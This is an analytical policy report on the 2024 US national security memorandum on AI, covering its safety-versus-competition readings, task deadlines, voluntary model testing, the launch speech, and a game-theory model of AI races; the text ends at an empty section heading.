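# Did the 2024 US national security memorandum on AI put winning the race ahead of safety?

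## The memorandum and the two ways of reading it

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was the first United States national security strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election and 88 days before he left office. In it he told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable AI models quickly and with safeguards. He also made the AI Safety Institute, a recently created office in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for the companies that build those models. President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. Since the week of its release, readers have disagreed over whether it put winning a technological race with China ahead of safety.

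### A president's instruction to agencies

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the agencies of the executive branch. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group in Washington, explains in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) that such a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order. It stays in force under the next president unless its text provides otherwise or a later directive supersedes it. Unlike an executive order, it does not have to be published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the president may classify it. The name changes with the administration. Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, Trump signs National Security Presidential Memoranda, and Biden signed 25 National Security Memoranda, the last of which was the one on AI.

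Obama's directive on cyber operations shows how secret and short-lived these instructions can be. He signed it in October 2012 without releasing it, and the public read it only in June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked it. Trump rescinded it in 2018 through a directive that his administration never published. Biden's memorandum on AI was far more open, but any successor could also withdraw it with a signature.

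### From the 2023 order to October 2024

The memorandum originated in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, Biden's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the 2023 order). Subsection 4.8 required the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy to submit a draft to the president within 270 days, by late July 2024. The stated purpose was a coordinated approach to "managing AI's security risks". In particular, the draft had to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in the "continued adoption" of AI, with assurance and risk-management practices wherever a use might affect people's rights or safety. It also had to direct action against adversaries' use of AI.

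Adoption was therefore part of the plan from the start, which counts against describing the memorandum as a sudden departure from a policy of pure caution. The final text also went beyond the two items in subsection 4.8, on both competition and safety. Biden added provisions on visas for AI specialists, the supply of chips and electricity, and government testing of commercial models before release.

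The process produced three documents. The first, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is public and nearly 40 pages long in its original form. The second is a classified annex, which officials told reporters deals mainly with threats from adversaries, according to Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024). Outsiders therefore cannot assess the part of the strategy most closely tied to rivalry with China. The third, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) (the Framework), covers the agencies' own use of AI. It lists the uses it prohibits and the "high-impact" uses it allows only with minimum safeguards.

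Biden set three objectives:

1. The United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
2. The government must harness powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, to achieve national security objectives.
3. The government must work with allies and partners towards a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally.

The first objective can be read both ways. The part of the memorandum that carries it out includes measures on visas, computing facilities and counter-espionage, which support a reading that stresses "lead", and several pages on testing, which support one that stresses "safe". *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is one of the fullest guides to the text. Its heading for the first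 objective is to maintain US leadership in developing advanced AI systems, without the words "safe, secure and trustworthy".

### Frontier models and two kinds of testing

The memorandum is mostly about frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI systems near the cutting edge of performance on public benchmarks or similar assessments. Familiar examples in 2024 were the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Allen and Goldston point out that the memorandum largely passes over the single-purpose AI of the previous decade, such as face recognition. The Framework, by contrast, applies to all kinds of AI. The memorandum's focus on frontier models affected the rest of the strategy because private companies build these models, and the government could neither adopt nor test them without those companies' cooperation.

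Biden assigned the testing to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department had set up in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. AISI had no regulatory power and relied on voluntary cooperation. It had signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025).

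Much of the argument about the memorandum depends on the difference between two kinds of testing. Safety testing checks whether a model could endanger the public, for example by helping someone make a weapon or attack computer systems. Assurance testing checks whether a system the government uses works reliably and stays under government control. A chatbot that could coach a novice through making a nerve agent is a safety problem even if no agency ever buys it. Software that miscounts tanks in satellite photographs is an assurance problem for the army that relies on it, though it may never matter to the public.

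The memorandum gave AISI the lead on unclassified safety testing of frontier models before their release, and gave nuclear risk and classified work to other agencies. It expressly excluded AISI from evaluating systems for the government's own national security use, which it left to whichever agency wanted the system. In practice the two roles were easy to confuse. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned in CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* that AISI might end up fielding complaints from vendors whose products a government purchaser had rejected.

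The two kinds of testing also affect speed differently. Commanders want tools that work, so assurance testing helps adoption even when it slows a particular purchase. Safety testing can give a company a reason to change or hold back a product that would have added to the American lead. A government could therefore expand assurance testing and truthfully describe its tests as rigorous while letting safety testing decline. Trump's replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has "assurance" as one of its four pillars, meaning that the systems agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

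### The competition reading

The competition reading holds that the memorandum moved US policy from limiting AI's risks to outpacing rival powers, above all China. Brianna Rosen, who had worked on the White House National Security Council, made this case in a collection of expert responses at Just Security, an online law and policy journal. She thought the memorandum was more a "call to action" than a call for restraint. Her evidence included the launch speech by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, which expressed an ambition to "win the competition for the 21st century". She argued that such language would not help to bring China and the rest of the world under common rules. But she also called the memorandum's new interagency processes a crucial first step.

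Much in the text and around it supports her. Allen and Goldston judged that most of the document details how the United States intends to outcompete China, although the text never names China. On the day of release, a senior official told reporters that failure to adopt AI could expose the country to strategic surprise by rivals "such as China" (Miller and Lennett, 2024, *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests*). A commentary for Australia's Lowy Institute described the focus on speed as a sharp contrast to earlier American guidance on AI ethics, and expressed doubt that the government could adopt AI safely if speed was the primary objective.

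People who read the memorandum this way disagreed about whether to welcome it. Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, was pleased that the administration took the threat of losing the global AI race seriously.

The weak point in this reading is the word "moved". Hanna Dohmen, also at Georgetown, observed that the memorandum closely followed Biden's earlier AI policies, including limits on chip exports meant to slow China's military use of AI. Those limits date from October 2022, a year before the 2023 order, so competition with China was hardly new in October 2024. The reading is easier to defend as a claim about which aim ranked first than as a claim that policy changed course.

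### The safety-institution reading

On the other reading, the memorandum's lasting effect was to give AI safety testing a permanent place in the national security system. A senior Biden official quoted by Allen and Goldston expressed this view most directly, saying that the memorandum "serves as a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute".

An official has an interest in saying so, but people outside the government saw something similar. Shea-Blymyer noted that AISI had so far produced only guidance and best practices. The memorandum gave it sole or shared responsibility for eight tasks due within a year, and widened its role to include technical research, working with industry and coordinating among agencies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, counted empowering AISI among the memorandum's "commendable actions" in its *FLI Statement on White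 House National Security Memorandum* (2024).

Both added reservations that weaken the description "permanent". Shea-Blymyer pointed out that the memorandum gave new duties to a body without significant funding or staff. The Future of Life Institute wanted compulsory requirements where the memorandum relied on companies' consent, and it warned against "a purely competitive approach" to AI. The charter is also part of a presidential directive, so a later president can revoke it.

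Both readings can be true, since one concerns the memorandum's main aim and the other its main effect. A government may well found a testing body because it expects trusted technology to spread faster, and Sullivan argued similarly at the launch. The readings conflict when a test causes delay, or when the money and staff for one purpose must come from the other.

### Who took part in the debate

Safety advocates such as the Future of Life Institute cared most about testing and about cooperation with rivals. China hawks cared about keeping advanced chips and American know-how from China. Arms-control experts watched for rules on nuclear command and autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association, the main American group in that field, covered the memorandum and the Framework together in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The memorandum made AI companies both prospective suppliers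 to the government and developers whose models the government wanted to test.

Civil-liberties groups fit neither reading well, because they worried about what American agencies would do to people with AI. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the memorandum left agencies to police themselves, Amy Miller reported in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (2024). China's state-run press assumed the competition reading. The Global Times' *Biden's memorandum on AI to disrupt cooperation, warn experts* (2024) presented the memorandum as a bid for a dominant position.

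### Five questions for each measure

The memorandum contains dozens of separate measures, and a measure on visas may support one reading while a measure on model testing supports the other. Five questions help determine which reading each measure supports.

1. *What does the measure say?* Tone is a poor guide here. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, counted 45 uses of "safety" and 22 of "human rights" in the memorandum, and still concluded in his response for Just Security that its underlying purpose was to get AI into every part of military, intelligence and police work.
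2. *How binding is it?* An order to an agency with a date attached differs from an invitation to a company, and the safety testing of commercial models was voluntary throughout.
3. *Who carries it out?* Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, noticed that agencies had to report to the president or the national security adviser, and that nobody had to report to Congress.
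4. *Which aim yields when speed and safety conflict?* The waivers in the Framework are the plainest case, since they let an agency's chief AI officer set safeguards aside for urgent work.
5. *Did it last?* Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned within days of the release that the rules might not survive a new administration. Allen and Goldston thought that Trump, if he won, might cancel some provisions and keep others.

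### Timeline

- **30 October 2023.** Biden signs the 2023 order, which calls for the memorandum in subsection 4.8.
- **24 October 2024.** Biden signs the memorandum with its classified annex, and the White House publishes the Framework.
- **January 2025.** Trump revokes the 2023 order on 20 January, his first day in office, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he orders a review of everything that agencies did under it. The memorandum itself stays in force.
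- **June 2025.** The Trump administration renames AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **5 June 2026.** Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds and replaces the memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first". By that measure, the document that Rosen had taken for a call to action had become the cautious one.

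## What the text orders, by when and with what force

Biden put his instructions to agencies in sections 3 to 6 of the memorandum, after two sections of reasons and objectives. Section 3 deals with the American AI industry, section 4 with the government's own use of AI, section 5 with international rules and section 6 with coordination between agencies. Section 3 contains both the visa measures and nearly all of the model testing, so the headings do not separate competition from safety. The instructions can be grouped by purpose into building the US lead, adopting AI in agencies, and managing risk.

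### The main tasks

To build the US lead in AI, Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal power to bring in foreign specialists in AI and chip design. He ordered a review of intelligence priorities to better detect foreign threats to AI and chip companies. He also ordered a list of weak points in the AI supply chain and a study of what gives American AI companies their advantage. The White House chief of staff's office had to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centres and for the power plants and transmission lines that supply them.

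The tasks on adoption cover procurement, hiring, staff training, and quicker approval of AI for military and intelligence computer systems. These tasks matter to a race with China, according to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Noteworthy* (2024), CNAS's line-by-line commentary on the memorandum, he wrote that if the best American laboratories are only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, but the Pentagon is five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the American lead "doesn't amount to much".

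To manage risk, Biden divided the testing of commercial models among AISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department. He told agencies to follow the Framework when writing rules for their own AI. He also told several departments to support better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The State Department had to produce a strategy for international AI norms, including guidance on dealing with competitors.

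The table lists the main tasks with the wording of the White House text. Deadlines run from 24 October 2024.

| Purpose | Task | Agency | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Bring in foreign AI and chip specialists | State, Defense, Homeland Security | Ongoing | "shall each use all available legal authorities" |
| Lead | Look for ways to speed up visas | National security adviser | 90 days | "shall convene" agencies "to explore actions" |
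| Lead | Review intelligence priorities | National Security Council staff, Director of National Intelligence | 90 days | "shall review" |
| Lead | List weak points in the AI supply chain | Director of National Intelligence | 180 days | "shall identify" |
| Lead | Speed up permits for data centres and power | White House chief of staff's office | None | "shall coordinate efforts" |
| Lead | Check foreign investments for access to AI secrets | Committee on Foreign Investment | None | "shall, as appropriate, consider" |
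| Adoption | Set up a working group on buying AI | Defense, Director of National Intelligence | 30 days | "shall establish" |
| Adoption | Form a coordination group of chief AI officers | Eleven agencies | 45 days | "shall form" |
| Adoption | Study the joint development of AI with allies | Defense | 150 days | "shall evaluate the feasibility" |
| Adoption | Recommend changes to procurement rules | The working group | 210 days | "shall provide" |
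| Risk | Build classified tests for cyber threats | NSA | 120 days | "shall develop the capability" |
| Risk | Build tests for nuclear risks | Energy | 120 days | "shall seek to develop the capability" |
| Risk | Write a strategy for international norms | State | 120 days | "shall produce" |
| Risk | Test at least two frontier models before release | AISI | 180 days | "shall pursue voluntary preliminary testing" |
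| Risk | Issue guidance to developers on testing | AISI | 180 days | "shall issue" |
| Risk | Agree standards for publishing biological models | National Science Foundation | 180 days | "shall seek to convene" publishers; standards "voluntary" |
| Risk | Write rules for the agency's own AI | Heads of departments | 180 days | "shall issue or update" |

### Safety and security as defined terms

The memorandum defines AI safety and AI security separately. AI safety means the mechanisms by which people and organisations reduce the potential for harm to individuals and society from AI models, the systems that contain them and the ways people use them. The definition covers malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour. AI security means practices that protect AI systems, including their training data and models, from cyber and physical attacks, theft and damage.

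A terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack is a safety problem, because the AI is helping to harm people. Security is about protecting the AI itself, for example from a spy who copies the chatbot's underlying model. Security in this sense is easy to reconcile with racing, because a rival that steals a model gets for free what an American company spent a fortune to build. Safety is harder to reconcile with it, since an unsafe model may still be the most capable one available.

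Scharre observed that the text focuses on the danger of rivals pulling ahead and on getting agencies to use AI sooner. He therefore found it significant that section 1 also covers harm that could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack sufficient protections. The definition of safety also includes such accidental harm, so Biden's orders to research AI safety extended to American systems that fail while Americans are using them.

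Biden's memorandum uses the phrase "safety, security, and trustworthiness" throughout but does not define "trustworthiness", as Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) pointed out in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*. They concluded that individual agencies could set their own minimum standards for it. The White House later kept a definition of AI security in NSPM-11 but did not include one of AI safety.

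### What a count of provisions can show

The memorandum sets 30 tasks with deadlines counted from the day of signature. Sixteen mainly concern risk, seven adoption and six the American lead, and one is a general progress report. Some of this sorting is debatable, because rules for an agency's own AI help it to adopt the technology as well as to control it, and a strategy on international norms can serve American influence. Even without the doubtful cases, at least 13 tasks on risk remain, all of them in subsection 3.3, on managing risks to AI safety, security and trustworthiness. That subsection takes up about five of the 21 pages in the government's printed edition, while talent, computing and counter-espionage together take up roughly three.

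These figures are hard to reconcile with the view of CSIS's Allen and Goldston that most of the document is about outcompeting China. One way to reconcile them is to treat testing as part of competing, which the text gives some support for. Subsection 3.3 opens with the argument that building the means to test AI is essential to "preserving United States AI leadership". A single provision can therefore serve both safety and competition, but a count has to assign it to one category.

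A count of deadlines also leaves out some of the most important measures. The orders to bring in foreign specialists, speed up permits and invest in AI have no fixed date, so they don't count toward the total for the American lead. The controls on chip exports to China, which the Commerce Department already ran under separate regulations, don't count either. The classified annex may contain more tasks. Deadlines may also reflect how new a job was. AISI was a young office that needed to be told what to produce, while the State Department had long experience issuing visas.

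The count shows that the drafters did detailed work on risk, with named agencies and dates, so safety was more than decoration in the text. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote for Just Security that guardrails were a theme throughout the memorandum. He warned against restricting American efforts too much, because China would not respect the same limits. The count cannot show which aim Biden would have given up if he had been forced to choose.

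### Strong and weak orders

Nearly every instruction uses "shall", which in a legal text expresses a command, so the differences in force come from the words that follow it. Within the same 120 days, the NSA had to develop a way of testing models for cyber threats, while the Energy Department had to "seek to" develop one for nuclear risks. The department could therefore comply by trying, even if it failed. The phrase "as appropriate" is weaker still, since the agency decides whether the order applies at all.

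Both the safety orders and the competition orders contain weak wording. Biden used "as appropriate" to qualify the order to research AI safety and the order to check foreign investments for access to AI secrets. Agencies planning new computing facilities only had to "consider" whether large-scale AI would be useful to them. On visas, the memorandum firmly ordered the use of all available legal authorities, but one task with a deadline required only a meeting to explore options.

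Some of the weakness comes from the limits of presidential power. Allen and Goldston read the verb "coordinate", in the order on permits, as a tacit admission that Congress and state and local governments hold much of the authority over budgets and regulation. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noted that new research spending and immigration reform usually require Congress to act. The memorandum's closing provisions make all its orders subject to available funds and give no outsider a right to enforce them in court.

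Enforcement therefore depended on the president's continued interest in agencies' reports. Seven departments and other bodies, including Defense, Commerce and State, had to report to the president on all their tasks within 270 days, and then every year for at least five more years.

### The calendar

Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025, the 88th day after he signed the memorandum. The next table shows when the 30 dated tasks fell due. The 270-day total includes the general progress report, which belongs to no single group.

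| Deadline | Date | Lead | Adoption | Risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23 November 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 45 days | 8 December 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 days | 22 January 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 120 days | 21 February 2025 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 150 days | 23 March 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 210 days | 22 May 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 240 days | 21 June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
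| 270 days | 21 July 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 365 days | 24 October 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 540 days | 17 April 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only two deadlines fell within Biden's term, one for setting up the working group on buying AI and the other for setting up the coordination group of chief AI officers. The 90-day tasks were due two days after his term ended. Agencies could finish the other 28 tasks early, but they were not obliged to complete them while Biden was in office. Every dated task on the American lead or on risk fell due under his successor, so the deadlines give little support to either reading. At most, they show that the first steps were towards adoption.

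The day after the signing, McKenzie (2024) reported in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that most deadlines would fall after Biden left office, which left much of the work to the next administration's discretion. Chilukuri said the same of every deadline after 20 January. Allen and Goldston noted that a new president would be in office for many of the deadlines whoever won the election, though they expected Kamala Harris, if elected, to continue most of Biden's AI policies.

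Signing the memorandum earlier would have brought only some of the remaining deadlines into Biden's term. The 2023 executive order set 26 July 2024 as the deadline for the draft. If Biden had signed it that day, another nine tasks would have come due before he left office, including the NSA's and the Energy Department's new testing capabilities. The ten tasks with 180-day deadlines, including AISI's model tests, would still have come due two days after his term ended.

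The dates also caused a practical difficulty for AISI, which had the same 180 days to test two models and to issue guidance on how to test them. John Miller of ITI, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, thought the testing deadline was realistic because AISI was already working with developers, but he questioned how the two timelines would fit together, according to Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift*.

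In the same article, Daniel Castro, who had welcomed the memorandum, predicted that a Trump administration would probably "just pull the plug" on it. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day but left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months. He rescinded it on 5 June 2026, seven weeks after the last of its dated tasks had fallen due.

AISI had to send the president its findings on frontier models by July 2025 and at least annually after that, and the departments' progress reports were due on the same schedule. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, contrasted the many one-time reports in the 2023 order with the memorandum's "more sustained approach", and cited its order to build an "enduring capability" for safety testing. The text supports that contrast, but only the first round of the yearly reports came due before the memorandum ended.

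### Voluntary tests and compulsory reports

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put more pressure on companies than the memorandum did. Subsection 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models with potentially dangerous uses. The companies had to report their training plans, the security of their models and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

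Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence and includes a power to demand information from companies. Commerce used that power on 26 January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developers of such models. In September, six weeks before Biden signed the memorandum, the department proposed quarterly reports in a Federal Register notice (2024). The Institute for Law & AI explained that the proposed rule would be legally enforceable, with possible civil and criminal penalties, whereas voluntary commitments let companies share only what they want, when they want.

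The memorandum contains no comparable duty. AISI's tests were voluntary for companies, and the order to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", so AISI could have complied without testing any models if every company had refused.

The memorandum added voluntary testing to the compulsory reporting Biden had ordered in 2023. Under the 2023 order, companies had to report on their own tests, but subsection 4.2 did not require them to give government testers a model or to hold back a dangerous one. Under the memorandum, AISI could examine a model itself before release if the developer agreed. Biden described the new testing as consistent with the earlier order and left the reporting duty in place for the rest of his term. That duty lost its presidential backing when Trump revoked the 2023 order, but the voluntary testing survived.

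Federal review of new models was still voluntary in mid-2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 in which Trump asked companies to let the government examine certain models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed public access to them. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, took this as a clear message that the programme was not fully voluntary. A directive's wording is therefore a poor guide to how freely a company can refuse, because the government has other powers over it.

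### The case against a pivot

Biden's earlier policies, such as the chip controls of October 2022, came before either document, so the contrast between compulsory reports and voluntary tests is hard to read as a turn from caution to competition within a year. CSET's Hanna Dohmen stressed the continuity with such measures. She said the rivalry with China "looms large as a backdrop" and argued that it had been there all along.

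The 2023 order supports her view. Its section on promoting innovation and competition told agencies to shorten visa processing for AI specialists and start a programme giving researchers access to computing power. Biden took up both measures again in the memorandum and said they were consistent with the earlier ones. The 2023 order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models with potential for cyberattacks. This measure against foreign rivals and criminals appears in the order's section on safety and security.

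Even the reporting duty, the toughest safety measure of the period, rested partly on a competitive argument. In its September 2024 notice, Commerce wrote that American defence companies would need to build advanced models into their products to remain internationally competitive, so the government needed to know which companies were developing such models and whether it should act to stimulate development. Commerce also wanted the test results so that it could prepare for accidents and for weapons made with AI. The duty's legal basis in defence production may have encouraged the department to stress industry, but the notice shows that competitiveness and safety were already closely linked.

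The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) presented the memorandum as building on the 2023 order, not as a change of direction. Any government would say this about its own policies, so it is weaker evidence than the memorandum's provisions.

Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS observed that in October 2024 Biden turned the recruitment of skilled foreigners into a national security priority, a bold step during an election campaign, but said little about training Americans. Officials told CSIS that early American strategy papers on nuclear and space technology had directly inspired the memorandum. Allen and Goldston give the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms build-up against the Soviet Union. They called the analogy imperfect because Biden was not proposing an arms build-up, but it suggests how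 large a contest the drafters had in mind.

The memorandum also gave a fuller public reason for the existing controls on chip exports. When Biden imposed them in 2022, the written justification was the Chinese military's use of advanced chips, especially in connection with weapons of mass destruction. According to Allen and Goldston, some allies thought this did not fully explain such a dramatic reversal of 25 years of trade policy. The larger reason, which officials had mostly not given in public, was the strategic importance of frontier AI. The memorandum put that reason in a presidential document two years after the controls began.

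## The launch speech and the claim that safeguards speed up adoption

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum on the day of its release in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He told an audience of future military, diplomatic and intelligence leaders that they would have to carry out the policy "with no time to lose". He wanted agencies to put AI to use faster than America's rivals while observing new safeguards. Sullivan argued that the safeguards would make agencies faster, although the two aims appear to conflict. If he was right, it matters much less which aim ranked first, at least for the AI that the government uses.

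### Why Sullivan wanted speed

Sullivan said AI differed from earlier technologies in three ways. The first was its pace. By 2018 scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, largely by hand, and by 2022 Google DeepMind had released AI predictions for hundreds of millions. The second was uncertainty about its future. Some of the experts he had met expected AI's abilities to grow exponentially within the decade and others expected a plateau, so he concluded that policy had to be ready for the whole range of forecasts. The third was that private companies were leading the work, whereas the government had led earlier work on nuclear physics and space flight.

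He said the American lead was "not guaranteed". He argued that a rival with weaker models could still gain the advantage by putting them into service first, and compared this to the best team losing because it never took the field. He wanted agencies to use the most advanced systems soon after companies developed them, as many private firms did. He also warned that the country would fall behind unless it quickly added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power. CSIS put total US generating capacity at the time at 1,250 gigawatts.

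Brianna Rosen based part of her competition reading on this speech, and its structure gives that reading some further support. Sullivan argued for safeguards in the part about adopting AI, and he called responsible use "profoundly in our self-interest". He presented safeguards there mainly as a means to another end. But anyone persuading military officers to accept new rules would probably stress the military advantage, whatever his own reasons for wanting them. The speech is therefore better evidence of how the White House promoted the policy than of what it would have given up.

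### How rules could make an agency faster

Sullivan argued that officials are slower to try a system when they doubt that it is safe and reliable, and that tests and standards remove some of that doubt. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said. As a precedent, he cited the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster because they brought certainty, confidence and compatibility.

On a press call the day before, White House officials explained the Framework's prohibited uses, and a senior official said that clear prohibitions would "accelerate experimentation and adoption". The official called it a paradox that agencies tend to experiment less when they lack clear rules on what they may legally do.

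Allen and Goldston of CSIS added a reason that they thought Sullivan had left out. Government staff may avoid AI because they fear breaking regulations they have never heard of, and this kind of career risk aversion is common in large bureaucracies. With a published list of banned uses and a procedure for getting risky uses approved, staff can see what they are allowed to do.

Suppose a manager at a border agency is thinking of buying a tool that summarises foreign shipping documents. If the tool succeeds, it is worth 10 points to her career, but if she turns out to have broken a rule, she loses 200. With no written rules, she puts the chance of an accidental breach at 10%. Her expected loss is then 20 points, twice the possible gain, so she does nothing. Headquarters then publishes one list of banned uses and another of uses that need safeguards. Summarising shipping documents is on neither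 list, so she lowers her estimate of the risk to 1%. Her expected loss falls to 2 points, and she buys a tool she would not have bought without the lists.

Suppose she also wants a tool that picks out travellers to search, and the rules require six months of testing for it. If she is cautious, she would never have bought it without rules, so even a slow procedure lets her adopt it sooner. A bolder colleague who guessed from the start that the risk was 1% would have bought it at once, so the rules delay him by six months. The argument holds where officials are cautious by default. Allen and Goldston's remark about bureaucracies makes that plausible for much of the government, but neither they nor Sullivan said how many projects unclear rules had stopped.

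The example also shows that rules can be clear without being strict. A single sentence permitting every lawful use would reassure the manager just as well and spare her colleague the wait. So the need for legal clarity is a reason to write rules down, but not to make them strict. Sullivan's point about reliability does give a reason for strict rules, because a promise of immunity doesn't make a faulty tool work, and a commander who has seen a tool fail will stop using it.

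That argument supports assurance testing, but it and the railway comparison apply poorly to safety testing of commercial models. Better brakes let a driver go faster because he knows he can stop, whereas a bad result in a safety test can only hold a model back. Sullivan defended testing before release mostly on different grounds, saying that the United States could not lead the world in AI if people did not trust its systems. That may be true of foreign customers in the long run, but it doesn't shorten the delay that testing causes.

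### The people outside the agency

An appeal to an agency's self-interest covers only the failures that the agency notices or suffers from. Suppose the border agency's search tool picks out 100 travellers a day, of whom five are smuggling. The agency records five catches and may reasonably call the tool a success and trust it, even though the other 95 travellers lose an hour or miss a flight.

On the press call, Patrick Tucker of Defense One raised this kind of error, citing new work from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, on the high rate of false alarms from commercial AI tools. The officials answered that agencies have to accredit their systems, that they would start with pilots and experiments, that lawyers were reviewing new legal questions, and that the government would keep updating the Framework. These steps may catch errors, but they all rely on government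 staff to judge the government's tools.

In the responses collected by Just Security, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union listed the decisions at stake, including whom to watch, search at the airport, put on a watchlist or treat as a military target. Besides objecting to self-policing, he said that the memorandum gave people no right to learn that an AI system had been involved in a decision about them and no way to get a mistake corrected, although White House budget office guidance covered both for other federal uses of AI. Sullivan's own reasoning partly supports Toomey, because people wrongly placed on a watchlist have information the agency lacks, and a system for hearing their complaints would make the tool more reliable.

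Sullivan did speak about such harms. He listed accountability, human oversight, and avoiding bias and discrimination among the Framework's commitments. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center agreed with part of his case, since civil-society groups had long argued that biased AI would not be very effective. But the argument that safeguards speed up adoption gives no reason to keep those that protect outsiders and slow the agency down.

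### A rival that hurries too

Sullivan's argument also leaves out how China might respond. If American agencies speed up and Chinese agencies do the same, the gap between them may not change, while both have less time for checks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

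Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

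A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety is

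s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and full enmity both begin with complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth a full point to it, so this adds 0.01 to its expected score. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster to the half of all races that it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected score by 0.005. The team gains overall, and the other team has the same reason to cut. Both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain from a further small cut would equal the loss. By then the chance of disaster is 50% and each team's expected score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, so both would have done better if neither had cut its safety.

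With half the enmity, winning instead of losing is worth only half a point at complete safety. A team's first cut to safety then gains it 0.005 points and loses it 0.005, so neither team has a reason to start cutting, and the chance of disaster is zero.

That happy result depends on the teams' ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

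| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every column, and more teams usually raise it. Five teams with full enmity and no information would face an 80% chance of disaster instead of 50%. The risk falls when capability matters more, because cutting corners then gains a team relatively little. With two fully hostile teams and no information, doubling µ, the importance of capability, to 2 eliminates the risk.

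### How well the model fits the United States and China

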